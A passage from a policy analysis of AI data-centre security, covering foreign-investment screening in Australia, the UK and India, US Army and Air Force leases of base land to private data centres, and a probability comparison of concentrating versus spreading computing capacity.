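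Meridian could remove that uncertainty by notifying the Treasurer voluntarily. But the Treasurer would keep a "last resort" power to change the terms or order a sale if Meridian had misled officials or its business had changed materially. Before using that power, the Treasurer would have to take advice from an intelligence agency and negotiate in good faith.

This system would have handled the Fufeng case better. The company's land in North Dakota was 12 miles from a base missing from the American lists, and an Australian Treasurer could have reviewed the purchase without first amending a regulation. With no list to search, a hostile buyer also can't look for bases that officials forgot to include. The drawback is that honest investors have to guess which facilities the government considers sensitive and what distance it considers too close.

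Australia has refused a deal over location at least once. In November 2015 the Treasurer, Scott Morrison, blocked the sale of the cattle company S. Kidman & Co to foreign buyers. About half of its largest cattle station, Anna Creek, lay inside the Woomera weapons-testing range. The owners sold Anna Creek separately to an Australian family, and in 2016 Morrison approved the sale of the rest to a company with a Chinese minority shareholder. Removing one piece of land from the deal solved the problem without banning the investor, but that would be harder with a data centre, where the land is usually the least valuable part.

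### Duties for Australian owners too

The critical infrastructure law applies regardless of who owns the site. Operators of the data centres it covers must tell the government who owns and controls the centres, maintain a programme for managing risks and report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. If the domestic intelligence agency finds a threat to security, a minister can order an operator to act, provided less drastic measures won't work.

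CFIUS can't review a purchase by an American buyer, but Australian law also applies to domestic owners. An Australian fund that bought a critical data centre in Sydney would have duties from the first day, including managing the risk that an untrustworthy contractor could damage the site. Operators must also minimise the risk of storing or processing sensitive operational information abroad. *Factsheet for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), from Australia's infrastructure security regulator, CISC, advises companies that rent data storage to understand "foreign ownership, control or influence" over it, wherever the data is.

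The weakness is that each operator assesses its own risks. Allens expects closer scrutiny of these duties as people come to see data centres as sites for critical "AI factories". Until then, an operator can have a long risk plan and still supervise its chiller contractor badly.

### Global Switch

A change of ownership at Global Switch, a British company that ran a data centre in Ultimo, in central Sydney, proved expensive for Australia. The Defence Department stored sensitive files in space it rented there. In December 2016 Elegant Jubilee, a Chinese consortium whose backers included the steel producer Jiangsu Shagang, agreed to buy 49 per cent of the parent company in London for £2.4 billion.

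The deal left the department with a landlord whose parent was almost half Chinese-owned. The department's servers stayed where they were, and no public evidence shows that the investors obtained defence data or tried to. In 2017 the department said it would move its data to another site by 2020, when its lease ended. Australian press reports put the cost at up to A$200 million.

The department missed its deadline, moving the most sensitive material but extending the lease to 2025 for the rest. Meanwhile, Chinese investors increased their combined stake in the parent to a majority. In October 2024 the Australian investment manager HMC Capital agreed to buy Global Switch's Australian business for about A$1.9 billion, a deal that removed the Chinese parent from the Sydney site nearly eight years after the first sale.

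Today a foreign buyer of 49 per cent would almost certainly need the Treasurer's approval first, because the data centre stored classified information. The Treasurer could require the company to keep the new shareholders out of the Australian business. That condition might have been much cheaper than moving the data, but it would have relied on the new owners' promise and on somebody checking that they kept it.

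A clause in the original lease could also have protected the department by letting it leave at the landlord's expense if the ownership changed. A tenant can ask for one without any new law. Such a clause is less useful to an AI developer with 100,000 chips in a building, because few other buildings would have enough power for them.

### Burgess's warning

The Chinese investors in Global Switch announced their purchase, but a foreign state that hid its investment would be harder to deal with. Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency ASIO, raised that possibility in an interview with The Age published on 22 November 2026. He warned that data centres and AI could expose Australia to foreign interference, according to The Star's *Australia spy chief warns of data centre, AI risks* (2026).

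Burgess described how a foreign state might secretly invest in a data centre to gain control of it, then use that control to access the technology or stored information, either in person or remotely. Astro Awani's *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif* makes clear that this scenario was hypothetical, though the Malaysian report relies on a Russian state news agency's summary of the interview.

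Richard Marles, the defence minister and deputy prime minister, responded on ABC television the same day. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) quotes him as saying that "in a sense it's not new", but that building data centres "creates a new vector" for foreign actors. He announced no new rule in those remarks, but said the government was very mindful of cybersecurity and would like to see American AI companies invest in Australia. Burgess had likewise called data centres "equal hype, opportunity, and threat".

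Australia's approval system would do little against the hypothetical investor at first. A state that hides behind an Australian front company won't notify the Treasurer, and the front company can give the infrastructure regulator false information about its owners. The ten-year call-in power is useful because the true owner may be discovered years later, but it depends on someone making that discovery.

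The closest public case involves Northern Minerals, an Australian rare-earths mining company. In February 2023 Australia's Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, stopped Yuxiao Fund, an investor with Chinese links, from roughly doubling its 10 per cent stake in the company. In June 2024 he ordered Yuxiao and four other foreign investors to sell shares amounting to about 10 per cent of the company. A year later the government took one of the five to court, alleging that it had not complied. Australia can therefore force investors to sell shares they already own, but the process took more than two years even though the company was listed and officials could read its share register. They would have less information about the ownership of a private data centre.

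The government had planned changes before Burgess spoke. It intends to expand the Treasurer's powers over conditions and enforcement, as Dechert notes, and from January 2027 it aims to decide all low-risk cases within 30 days. A foreign purchase of a critical data centre shouldn't qualify as low-risk, because critical infrastructure is listed as a sensitive sector. But the 2026 policy promises to prioritise, where possible, data-centre proposals that meet the government's published expectations for the industry. Treasury staff will therefore be under pressure both to examine these projects more closely and to approve them sooner.

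Customers also bear some of the responsibility. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, considers foreign control of AI suppliers a matter for company boards, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. A board can ask a supplier who owns it but has no better way than the Treasury to verify the answer.

### The United Kingdom: buyers of any nationality

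When Elegant Jubilee bought into Global Switch in London, Britain had no general law that made investors notify the government of such deals. The National Security and Investment Act has required notification since January 2022. A buyer must get approval before its stake rises above 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the shares or votes in certain businesses in 17 sectors, including data infrastructure.

The UK requires anyone buying a qualifying data centre business to notify the government, whether the buyer is a British pension fund or a Chinese company. Foreign buyers therefore can't avoid notification by using a local front company, though officials still need to know who is behind the buyer to judge the risk. The rule also produces a lot of paperwork about harmless deals. In the year to March 2025 the government received 1,143 notifications and issued 17 final orders, which impose conditions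 on a deal, block it or unwind it.

Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to begin a full assessment, which can take up to 30 more. The minister can add another 45. A deal that needed approval and went ahead without it is void, so the buyer may not own what it paid for. The company can also be fined up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. These consequences give a foreign investor a stronger reason to notify than it would have in most American cases.

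The 2021 regulations define "data infrastructure" narrowly. They mainly cover businesses that run or have access to infrastructure used by listed public authorities, and sites where public telecom networks connect to each other. A new AI campus with only commercial customers might not be covered. In July 2025 the government proposed adding data centres that house other companies' equipment, which would bring in many of the large data-centre landlords.

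The minister can also call in deals outside the compulsory rules, up to five years after completion and within six months of learning about them. This power covers smaller stakes that bring material influence over a company, as well as assets such as land.

Meridian would not need investment approval simply to start a data centre business in England, but the minister could call in its purchase or lease of the land for review. According to the government's statement on how it uses this power, land may pose a risk because it is close to a sensitive site. As in Australia, there is no fixed distance. Meridian could notify the government voluntarily, and if officials cleared the purchase, the minister could not call it in later unless Meridian had given them false information.

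Location influenced a British order in November 2022, when the government told Nexperia, a Dutch chip manufacturer with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 per cent of a factory in Newport, Wales. One reason was that the site could give the owner access to expertise at nearby semiconductor companies. The same reasoning would apply to a site near a naval dockyard. Nexperia kept the factory for 16 months after the order, until it completed the sale in March 2024.

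UK planning law addresses the physical effects of building near a base. Local authorities must consult the Ministry of Defence about certain developments in zones around military airfields, radio sites and explosives stores. The ministry can object that a building is too tall or would interfere with equipment. These checks apply to British and foreign developers alike, but they are not designed to identify a developer's beneficial owner, so an official might assess a building without learning who paid for it.

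### Critical status and the cyber bill

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The designation mainly gave the industry a dedicated team of officials and priority access to government help during an attack or power failure. It did not require operators to hold a licence or give ministers new powers over owners.

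The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, was meant to add legal duties. As introduced, it covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company used the site only for its own business. Fewer than ten NVL72 racks would reach the one-megawatt threshold, so nearly any AI compute facility that rented out space would be covered.

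Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, report a serious incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72. The most serious breaches could bring fines of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The government could also direct an operator to take specific steps to protect national security.

The power to issue directions matters most for a site near a base. Investment screening requires a purchase, while a direction could go to a British company that had owned its data centre for 20 years but had just hired a contractor who raised security concerns. But the bill deals with threats to network and information systems, so it would be awkward to use against physical surveillance, such as a camera on the roof pointed at submarines in the harbour.

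### India: Google's campuses at Visakhapatnam

Visakhapatnam, a port in the state of Andhra Pradesh, is a good test of how India handles location. The Indian Navy's Eastern Naval Command has its headquarters in the city, and India builds nuclear-powered submarines there. The city's airport has shared its runway with a naval air station, INS Dega. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in and around the city, with undersea cables and an initial gigawatt of computing capacity.

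Google's plans involve three sites. Distances here are approximate, because the published maps are not precise enough to measure from fence to fence.

| Campus | Where it is | Nearest major naval site |
|---|---|---|
| Adavivaram | On the northern edge of the city | The dockyard and INS Dega, both roughly 10 km away |
| Tarluvada | In the countryside north of the city | The same sites, roughly 25 km away |
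| Rambilli | About 50 km south-west, in Anakapalli district | INS Varsha, a new base on the coast of the same subdistrict |

Rambilli is the most striking choice because the navy has been building INS Varsha there to house nuclear submarines, and such a base is partly meant to keep their movements hard to observe. All three campuses would fall within 100 miles of a naval base, the larger of the two American zones, but this test is weak here because most of the city would too.

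India's investment rules barely address ownership or location. Foreign companies can generally own 100 per cent of an Indian data centre without government approval. The main exception, introduced in April 2020, requires approval for investors from countries that share a land border with India, or whose beneficial owners come from one. India introduced the rule chiefly with China in mind. The Home Ministry checks such proposals for security risks.

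Google is American, so it does not need this approval. Its main partner for the buildings, AdaniConneX, is half-owned by the Indian conglomerate Adani and half-owned by EdgeConneX, an American company controlled by the Swedish investment firm EQT. Neither the United States nor Sweden borders India. A Chinese investor, by contrast, could need approval for a small data centre in the middle of India, far from any base. The test is a reasonable measure of who might be hostile, but it does not take the data centre's location into account.

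Other laws give the security agencies some say. Google's telecom partner, Airtel, needs a licence to land international cables, and laying them in Indian waters requires permissions involving the home and defence ministries. Since 2021, telecom operators have also had to buy new network equipment from approved sources. This rule should cover Airtel's switches, but probably not the servers or backup batteries in Google's own buildings.

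Developers need clearance for tall structures within about 20 km of an airfield, and military authorities can restrict building close to a defence site, often within 100 metres or less. The height rules would be relevant at Adavivaram, but they protect aircraft from buildings and would not stop someone from watching aircraft from a building of the permitted height.

Neither the national nor the state government appears to have published a security review of the project, though one may still have taken place. India seldom publishes such assessments, and the state government, which chose and allotted the land, could have consulted the navy before offering it to Google. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, or whether the navy asked for changes.

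There is also no public sign of a dispute between Google and the navy. The recorded opposition concerns other issues. Farmers at Tarluvada objected to losing land and to the compensation offered. The Human Rights Forum, an Indian campaign group, warned about demand for water and electricity, and environmentalists worried about the reservoir and wildlife sanctuary near Adavivaram.

Australians have raised similar objections. Information Age reported that a proposed data centre in rural Queensland, with the American AI developer Anthropic as its main tenant, drew 595 public submissions that opposed the project or asked for a delay over environmental concerns, and only two that expressed outright support. Few residents can judge what a data centre might reveal about a submarine base, but they can see a pipeline or a lost field.

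If India found a security problem at Visakhapatnam, its powers would depend on which permissions the company held. In May 2025 the aviation security regulator withdrew the clearance of Çelebi, a Turkish company that handled baggage and cargo at Indian airports, citing national security but giving no details. Çelebi sued, and in July the Delhi High Court upheld the decision after reading evidence that the company was not allowed to see. An American court had given Ralls, the wind-farm developer, the right to see the unclassified evidence in its case.

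Çelebi needed a clearance to work at airports, so withdrawing the clearance ended its business there almost at once. Data centre operators do not need an equivalent clearance. The government would have more direct control over the cables, through Airtel's licence, but cutting an AI hub off from its foreign customers would be a drastic way to deal with a suspicious maintenance contractor.

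## Why are armed forces leasing base land to private data centres, and who vets the tenants?

In Visakhapatnam, an Indian state government chose land near naval bases and offered it to Google. The US Army and Air Force have gone further, inviting private developers since October 2025 to propose data centres on land at 19 of their own bases. This looks inconsistent, because the US government can force a foreign owner off land within a mile of a base, or within 100 miles of some bases.

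The two policies conflict less than they seem to. CFIUS can review a data centre outside a base only if a foreign investor or buyer is involved. On a base, the military chooses the tenant, writes the lease and can inspect the site, even if the tenant is American. A lease could therefore cover the contractors, components and customers that CFIUS often has no power to review, but the terms the armed forces have published are much more detailed about electricity than about tenants.

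### How the military rents out land

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Leases*) lets a military department lease land it controls but does not currently need, as long as the land is not formally surplus. The military keeps the land, and the developer pays for, owns and runs the buildings, then restores the site before the lease ends. The armed forces call this an enhanced use lease.

The rent must be at least the fair market value, but the developer can pay in services instead of cash. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, such payments could support gyms and chapels, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*

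By default, the statute, as reprinted by FindLaw, limits leases to five years and lets the military revoke them at any time. The head of the military department can waive either condition by finding that this would promote national defence or serve the public interest. Developers will press for both waivers, because the default conditions would make a data centre almost impossible to finance. Lenders would be risking billions of dollars on a building whose owner could lose the site at short notice. But the right to revoke is the military's strongest remedy against a tenant that turns out to be a security risk. If the Army gives up that right, officials will depend on whatever narrower grounds for eviction the lease contains.

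The U.S. Code's *Real property transactions* requires a military department to notify congressional committees and wait before it enters into certain property deals, including most leases of federal land with a market rent above $750,000 a year. A lease for a large data centre will almost certainly exceed that threshold, which is only about $540 an acre per year for a plot of 1,384 acres, the size of the one at Fort Bliss in Texas. The committees can object during the wait, but the department does not need their approval of the tenant.

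### The offers so far

| Date of offer | Service | Where | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Air Force | Five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee | AI data centres of more than 100 megawatts |
| January 2026 | Army | Fort Bliss, Fort Hood, Fort Bragg and Dugway Proving Ground | Data centres |
| April 2026 | Air Force | Three bases in Alaska | Up to 12 data centres |
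| June 2026 | Army | Seven installations, including West Point | Power plants |
| November 2026 | Army | Nine installations | Power plants, preferably with data centres |

In early 2025, the U.S. Air Force used its *Commercial Data Center RFI* to gauge interest in up to 620 acres south of the flightline at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. That October it offered just over 3,100 acres at five bases, about two-thirds of it at Edwards, where the Air Force tests many of its new aircraft. Bidders had to show that they had recently built three large AI data centres, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025). This requirement tests experience but reveals little about who owns the bidder. An offer in Alaska covered 4,700 acres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*.

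The Army has come closer to building data centres. On 26 March 2026 it provisionally chose the American investment firm Carlyle for the plot at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data-centre company, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) projected that Fort Bliss would start operating in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, and Dugway in the 2029 fiscal year. The companies are likely to invest billions of dollars in each project, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

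In March, each company won the exclusive right to negotiate a lease, and the Army said the deals were not final. The Army chose them 31 days after the 23 February bid deadline. CFIUS has about that long to answer a short declaration, and the Army also had to compare finances, engineering and power supplies. A serious check of the owners would therefore have to continue during the negotiations.

The June offer covered only power plants. Under the U.S. Army's *RFP for ENHANCED USE LEASE (“EUL”) OPPORTUNITY COMMERCIAL POWER GENERATION*, developers would normally sell their electricity to outside customers but would supply the base in any grid outage longer than four hours. In September the Army provisionally selected three developers for projects at six installations (Patel, 2026, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*).

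### Nine installations in November

On 19 November 2026 the Army combined the two ideas by offering land at nine bases: the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, the Sierra depot in California, the Tooele depot in Utah, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. Proposals are due by 18 January 2027.

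*Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. The Army's earlier leases were to last 50 years. A shorter term gives the Army an earlier chance to replace a bad tenant, but gives the developer less time to recover the cost of a power plant.

In return for the land, the Army mainly wants electricity. It prefers a power plant and a data centre together. A developer may offer a power plant alone, but the Army will reject any bid for only a data centre, according to the notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (J News Network, 2026) reports that the plant must be able to restore power to the base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it going for at least 14 days.

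The fourteen-day requirement is hard to meet with batteries alone. A base that draws 50 megawatts would use 16,800 megawatt-hours in that time, and a battery that could run it for four hours would have to be 84 times as large to last two weeks. In practice, the developer needs a generator with a dependable fuel supply. The Army will accept gas turbines, fuel cells and advanced nuclear reactors, among other options. Pipeline gas may be a weak choice because a disaster or attack that brings down the grid could also stop the gas. The published accounts do not mention a requirement to store two weeks of fuel on the base.

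The requirement also falls well short of the Pentagon's goal. Cook describes new rules under which most American bases must be able to operate for at least three months without outside supplies. A plant that only just met the lease requirement would cover less than a sixth of that period.

The Army's first choice is physically isolated data-centre campuses suitable for Top Secret work and built to ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' security standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. Its second choice is a large AI facility whose total power use is at most 1.15 times what its computers consume, a lower ratio than usual. Water use must be neutral or better, which will be difficult at the desert depots in Utah and California because one common way to cut a cooling system's power use is to evaporate water.

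The preference for Top Secret campuses is the strongest security measure in the published terms, since ICD 705 covers construction, alarms and access in detail. But it is not a requirement, and few commercial customers need such a building, so a developer who built one would depend on work from the government and its contractors. In the January offer, the Army required projects to be viable without any commitment from it. If it does the same now, many bidders will find an ordinary AI campus easier to finance.

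### What the published terms require of tenants

The leases may be stricter than the public notices. For the January offer, the U.S. Army attached a sample lease that bidders had to accept largely as written, according to its *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers*. The table covers the notices, official answers and detailed reports about the offers.

| Question | Army | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
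| May foreign investors own part of the tenant? | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Must the military approve subtenants and computing customers? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who approves the equipment? | January bidders had to submit a plan for supply-chain risks, but no approved list is mentioned | Not stated |
| How do workers enter? | January bidders had to submit a plan for physical security | Through a separate entrance if possible, otherwise under the base's security rules |
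| Can officials inspect? | Yes, under the earlier leases | Not stated |
| What can the base demand in an emergency? | Electricity for 14 days, in the November offer | First refusal on power from any dedicated plant |

The main check on Army tenants is a security plan that bidders write themselves. DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* reports that January bidders had to explain how they would reduce cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. It is reasonable to ask bidders for a plan because they know their own systems best, but they can leave out a supplier that might raise concerns. The notice also sets no minimum standard, such as one of RAND's security levels.

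Nobody outside the Army can tell how thoroughly it checks who owns its tenants. The Army Corps of Engineers negotiates the leases and gives technical advice, including on environmental review. It has long experience with land and construction, but tracing shareholders through offshore partnerships requires different skills. The Pentagon has an office that assesses foreign investors for CFIUS and could help, but the notices do not give it a formal role.

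CFIUS is unlikely to vet the tenants of the first two projects, because Carlyle is American, and so are KKR and BlackRock, whose funds jointly own CyrusOne. Passive foreign investors in their funds would not normally trigger a review. But the owners could change during a 50-year lease. Global Switch, a data-centre company, acquired Chinese shareholders in the middle of its lease with Australia's Defence Department. Commercial landlords commonly insist on approving a new tenant. A clause that also covered changes in the tenant's owners would be just as important here, and the Army's sample lease may contain one.

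The customers who rent computing power are the hardest to check. The Air Force's sites will "primarily support commercial use", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. As elsewhere in the United States, a Chinese company could probably rent chips on a base in Texas without an export licence. The military landlord could ban such customers with one sentence in the lease, and has little reason not to publish that sentence.

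Stricter rules would apply if the government bought computing from the data centre. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Perkins Coie, lists cybersecurity certification, incident reports, data-handling rules and audits among the usual conditions of a federal contract. These conditions apply to companies that sell services to the government, so a tenant with only private customers could avoid many of them. Under its lease notice, the U.S. Air Force may buy computing from its tenants but is not obliged to.

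The emergency rights in the published terms mostly concern electricity. The terms do not let a commander take over the computers, disconnect a customer or send the staff home during a crisis. A commander could presumably close the gates, but that would be a crude response to one suspicious technician and would not stop anyone with remote access.

### Would a guarded fence make the data centre safer?

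Supporters of the policy argue that a base already has guards, gates and spare land. A thief who wants model weights or GPUs would have to get past soldiers as well as the company's own security staff, and drivers and contractors would need a reason to be there. For a developer worried about spies, that is an advantage over a civilian site.

The Air Force's plans would partly remove the protection a data centre gets from being on a base. Officials say they will try to "move the fence" so that workers can reach the data centre without passing through base security. If they succeed, thousands of construction workers will stay off the base, but the data centre will be outside the guarded area, much like a neighbouring private site except that the Air Force will own the land. If the fence cannot move, the base's guards will help protect the building, but workers will have to meet the base's security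 requirements and the base will have many more people to screen every morning. The Air Force has to choose at each site between keeping the workers off the base and keeping the data centre inside the guarded area.

Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One that with many people coming onto a base, "there is a lot of room for potential espionage", and also mentioned sabotage. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries, launched them near several air bases and hit parked bombers. A large building site beside a runway would give an attacker a plausible reason to bring in lorries every day. Screening can reduce that risk, but guards would have to search a lot of machinery they do not understand.

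A private data centre also gives an enemy a second target on the base. Iran said it struck Amazon's data centre in Bahrain because the site supported American military work. An attacker could more easily make that claim about a data centre inside an American base, even if all its customers were shops and banks. Most of the bases on offer are far from any likely front line, so the greatest danger is probably from saboteurs inside the country and from long-range missiles in a major war. Many of these bases would be targets in such a war anyway.

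The best argument for the policy is backup power. Military bases mostly rely on the civilian grid, and a new plant that a developer pays for could keep a base running through a long blackout. How much the base benefits depends on who gets the electricity first. If the plant produces just enough for the AI campus, the base can take its share only by shutting down some of the computers. The tenant may have promised its customers uninterrupted service, so the lease should specify who has priority in a blackout.

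According to Prior, defence officials have also argued that data centres on bases would make the military less dependent on commercial cloud companies for sensitive data. That could be true of a Top Secret campus, but it is a poor argument for the Air Force's projects, which private companies will own and which are "not meant to primarily support mission data requirements".

Leasing base land gives developers only a limited speed advantage. The military already owns the land, and a 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up permits for data centres. But Doran and colleagues warn that environmental, cultural and land-use reviews could make building on federal land harder and slower than the industry wants. The Army had to reduce the area it offered at Fort Bliss because of cultural and environmental concerns. Developers may still accept the delay if they would otherwise wait a long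 time for a grid connection elsewhere.

Pettyjohn also worried that the government would never regain control of the land. On paper, the tenant must leave and restore the site, but if a base has relied on the tenant's power plant for 25 years, its commander may be very reluctant to have the plant demolished.

### Congress objects, and the Army objects back

In early June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee voted down data-centre amendments to the annual defence bill, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026). Three weeks later, the separate House bill that funds the Pentagon included language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

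Objections grew louder in July. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026) relayed a Politico report about lawmakers who wanted to slow the leasing. Prior reports that critics thought the Pentagon had not dealt with the strain on nearby communities' power and water.

Cory Mills, a Republican representative from Florida, proposed the measure most relevant to security. It would bar companies that lease military land from installing or operating data-centre equipment containing certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other parts that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they are made. The House passed it that month as part of the defence bill. It would come closer than any existing American rule to an equipment standard for private data centres, though it would apply only to those on military land.

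The Army opposed the House bill's security rule partly because of the cost to investors. It warned that the bill could jeopardise more than $1.3 billion of private investment, according to *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*, a Newsmax article excerpted on an internet forum by BenLurkin (2026). The warning may well be accurate, because American developers depend on Chinese parts such as optical transceivers. But the Army hopes to collect rent from the same tenants whose equipment it is supposed to check. In the January notice, it described its objective as maximising its financial return, although it reserved the right to choose a lower bid.

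A House vote does not make the ban law, because negotiators from both chambers had to agree on a final bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the text prepared for the House floor, is dated 8 December. Until a ban is enacted, tenants are bound only by their leases and the general rules on equipment. The programme continued after the July objections: the Army chose its power developers in September and made its largest offer in November.

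### What can the neighbours do?

Grand Forks could stop Fufeng's corn mill because the project needed an agreement with the city, which a data centre on federal land may not need. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) describes local leaders trying to balance residents' complaints against their towns' traditional support for the military. The land under consideration for a data centre near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska includes a military recreation area that local families use.

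In San Diego, the possible site is NAVWAR, a Navy property. According to Elmer (2026), in *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site*, city officials are working on a ban on data centres but would be nearly powerless to stop one there.

The armed forces ask developers to consider the neighbours. The Army's January bidders had to describe how they would assess local opinion and any opposition. The Air Force wants a plan to protect local utilities. For the November offer, the Army asks developers to avoid drawing on aquifers and to use sources such as recycled industrial water. These conditions are useful, but the military decides whether a bidder has met them, and local towns have no vote in that decision.

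A town may have more influence over what a data centre needs from outside the base. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told DefenseScoop that a data centre at Fort Hood would probably affect the nearby city of Copperas Cove and some of its water resources. He also warned that a site on federal land could be exempt from local taxes while requiring more local infrastructure. If a developer needs a city's pipes, roads or treatment plant, the city can bargain over the price and conditions. A campus with its own power plant and recycled water would need much less from the city, so the Army's efforts to reduce the strain on its neighbours could also reduce their bargaining power.

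## Is it safer to concentrate computing capacity or to spread it out?

Spreading computing capacity across more sites makes it harder to inspect but helps services keep running through a disaster. If developers built on all 19 bases that the Army and Air Force have offered, the United States would have 19 more AI sites to guard and 19 more groups of tenants to vet, but it would lose a smaller share of its computing capacity if a fire or an attack destroyed one of them.

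A government can spread AI compute facilities among regions of its own country or among allied countries. Within one country, the same courts, police and security clearances cover every site, no chips cross a border, and a blackout in one region leaves the others running. But a war or a change of national policy can affect them all. If the sites are in several allied countries, some are more likely to survive such events, and the allies get computing they can reach without an undersea cable. However, the chips' owner has to deal with more governments, contractors and foreign intelligence services, and somebody has to check that the chips arrive.

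Concentrating computing capacity at a few sites makes protection cheaper, because much of the cost of protecting a site doesn't depend on its size. A new Patriot air-defence battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, about 3 per cent of the estimated capital cost of Stargate Abilene. Splitting Abilene's capacity equally among ten sites would require a battery at each, which would add about a third to each site's cost.

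### Ten sites at 2 per cent each

Suppose each site a company uses has a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious breach, in which an attacker steals the data stored there and puts the site out of action. This figure is invented. Suppose also, for now, that a breach at one site does not affect the chance of a breach at another. A company with ten sites then has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, chance of at least one breach in a year, compared with 2 per cent for a company with one site.

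That difference matters most for a model's weights, because a thief who copies them from one site does not need to break into the other nine. If all ten sites held the weights for ten years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single site. To bring the combined yearly risk back down to 2 per cent, the company would have to cut the risk at each site to about a tenth of the single site's.

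For computing capacity, the ten sites look much better. The chance of losing all of them in the same year is 0.02¹⁰, which is almost nil, and the chance of losing five or more is less than one in a million. Spreading capacity out replaces a small chance of losing all of it with a larger chance of losing a tenth. The expected loss is 2 per cent of capacity in both cases, because ten sites suffer ten times as many breaches but each breach takes out a tenth as much capacity.

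A developer could keep the weights of an unreleased model at one or two heavily guarded sites, and run models that anyone can already download at as many sites as it liked.

Real attackers also choose their targets, and they would look for the least careful of the ten sites, so the security of the worst site matters more than the average. But an enemy would spend far more to attack a single site that held all of a country's AI chips, so 2 per cent might be much too low for that site.

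### When sites fail together

Ten sites may share the same firmware, gas pipeline or administrator. In the table, each site's yearly risk stays at 2 per cent, but some of that risk can come from a shared cause that hits all ten at once.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach | Chance of losing every site | Expected share of capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten independent sites | 18% | Almost nil | 2% |
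| Ten sites, with half of each site's risk from a shared cause | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Ten sites that always fail together | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When half the risk is shared, the chance of losing everything is half that with a single site, although the company has paid to build and guard ten. The chance of at least one breach also falls as more of the risk is shared, but only because the table holds each site's total risk at 2 per cent. In practice, a bad supplier usually adds to a site's other risks.

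Two failures in July 2024 each had a single cause that affected many sites at once. On 10 July, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which suddenly removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The switch protected each data centre, but losing so much demand at once put the grid at risk. Nine days later, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Being far apart did not protect the computers, because they all ran the same software.

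AI sites share power systems on a much larger scale. According to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific together host over 90 per cent of the leading firms' projected AI capacity, with sites clustered inside those regions. Texas could have 12.1 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, a quarter of the world total projected by Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*.

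Developers in Texas plan 5.3 gigawatts of on-site generation by then, which would help in an ordinary blackout. But most of the on-site power planned for American AI data centres would come from natural gas. In February 2021, cold from a winter storm shut down gas wells and power stations in Texas at the same time, so an on-site gas plant could fail along with the grid.

Computing capacity is more concentrated than a map of data centres suggests, because sites far apart can have the same owner. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An intruder who took over the right administrator's account at one of these companies might gain access to data centres in a dozen states.

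### How much is in one place?

No single site holds most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's database lists 99 AI data centres whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, accounts for about 8 per cent of that, and the five largest together for 28 per cent. Their shares of the world total would be smaller, because the database does not cover every site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it covered 44 per cent of global AI computing in September 2026, when it listed 86 sites.

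Xie and colleagues estimate that the United States had 67 per cent of the world's AI capacity in 2024, and they expect its share to reach 73 per cent by 2030 if companies carry out their announced plans. Four campuses would then hold about a fifth of the world total. China would have about 5 per cent, but the inventory behind these figures relies on public evidence and may well miss Chinese sites.

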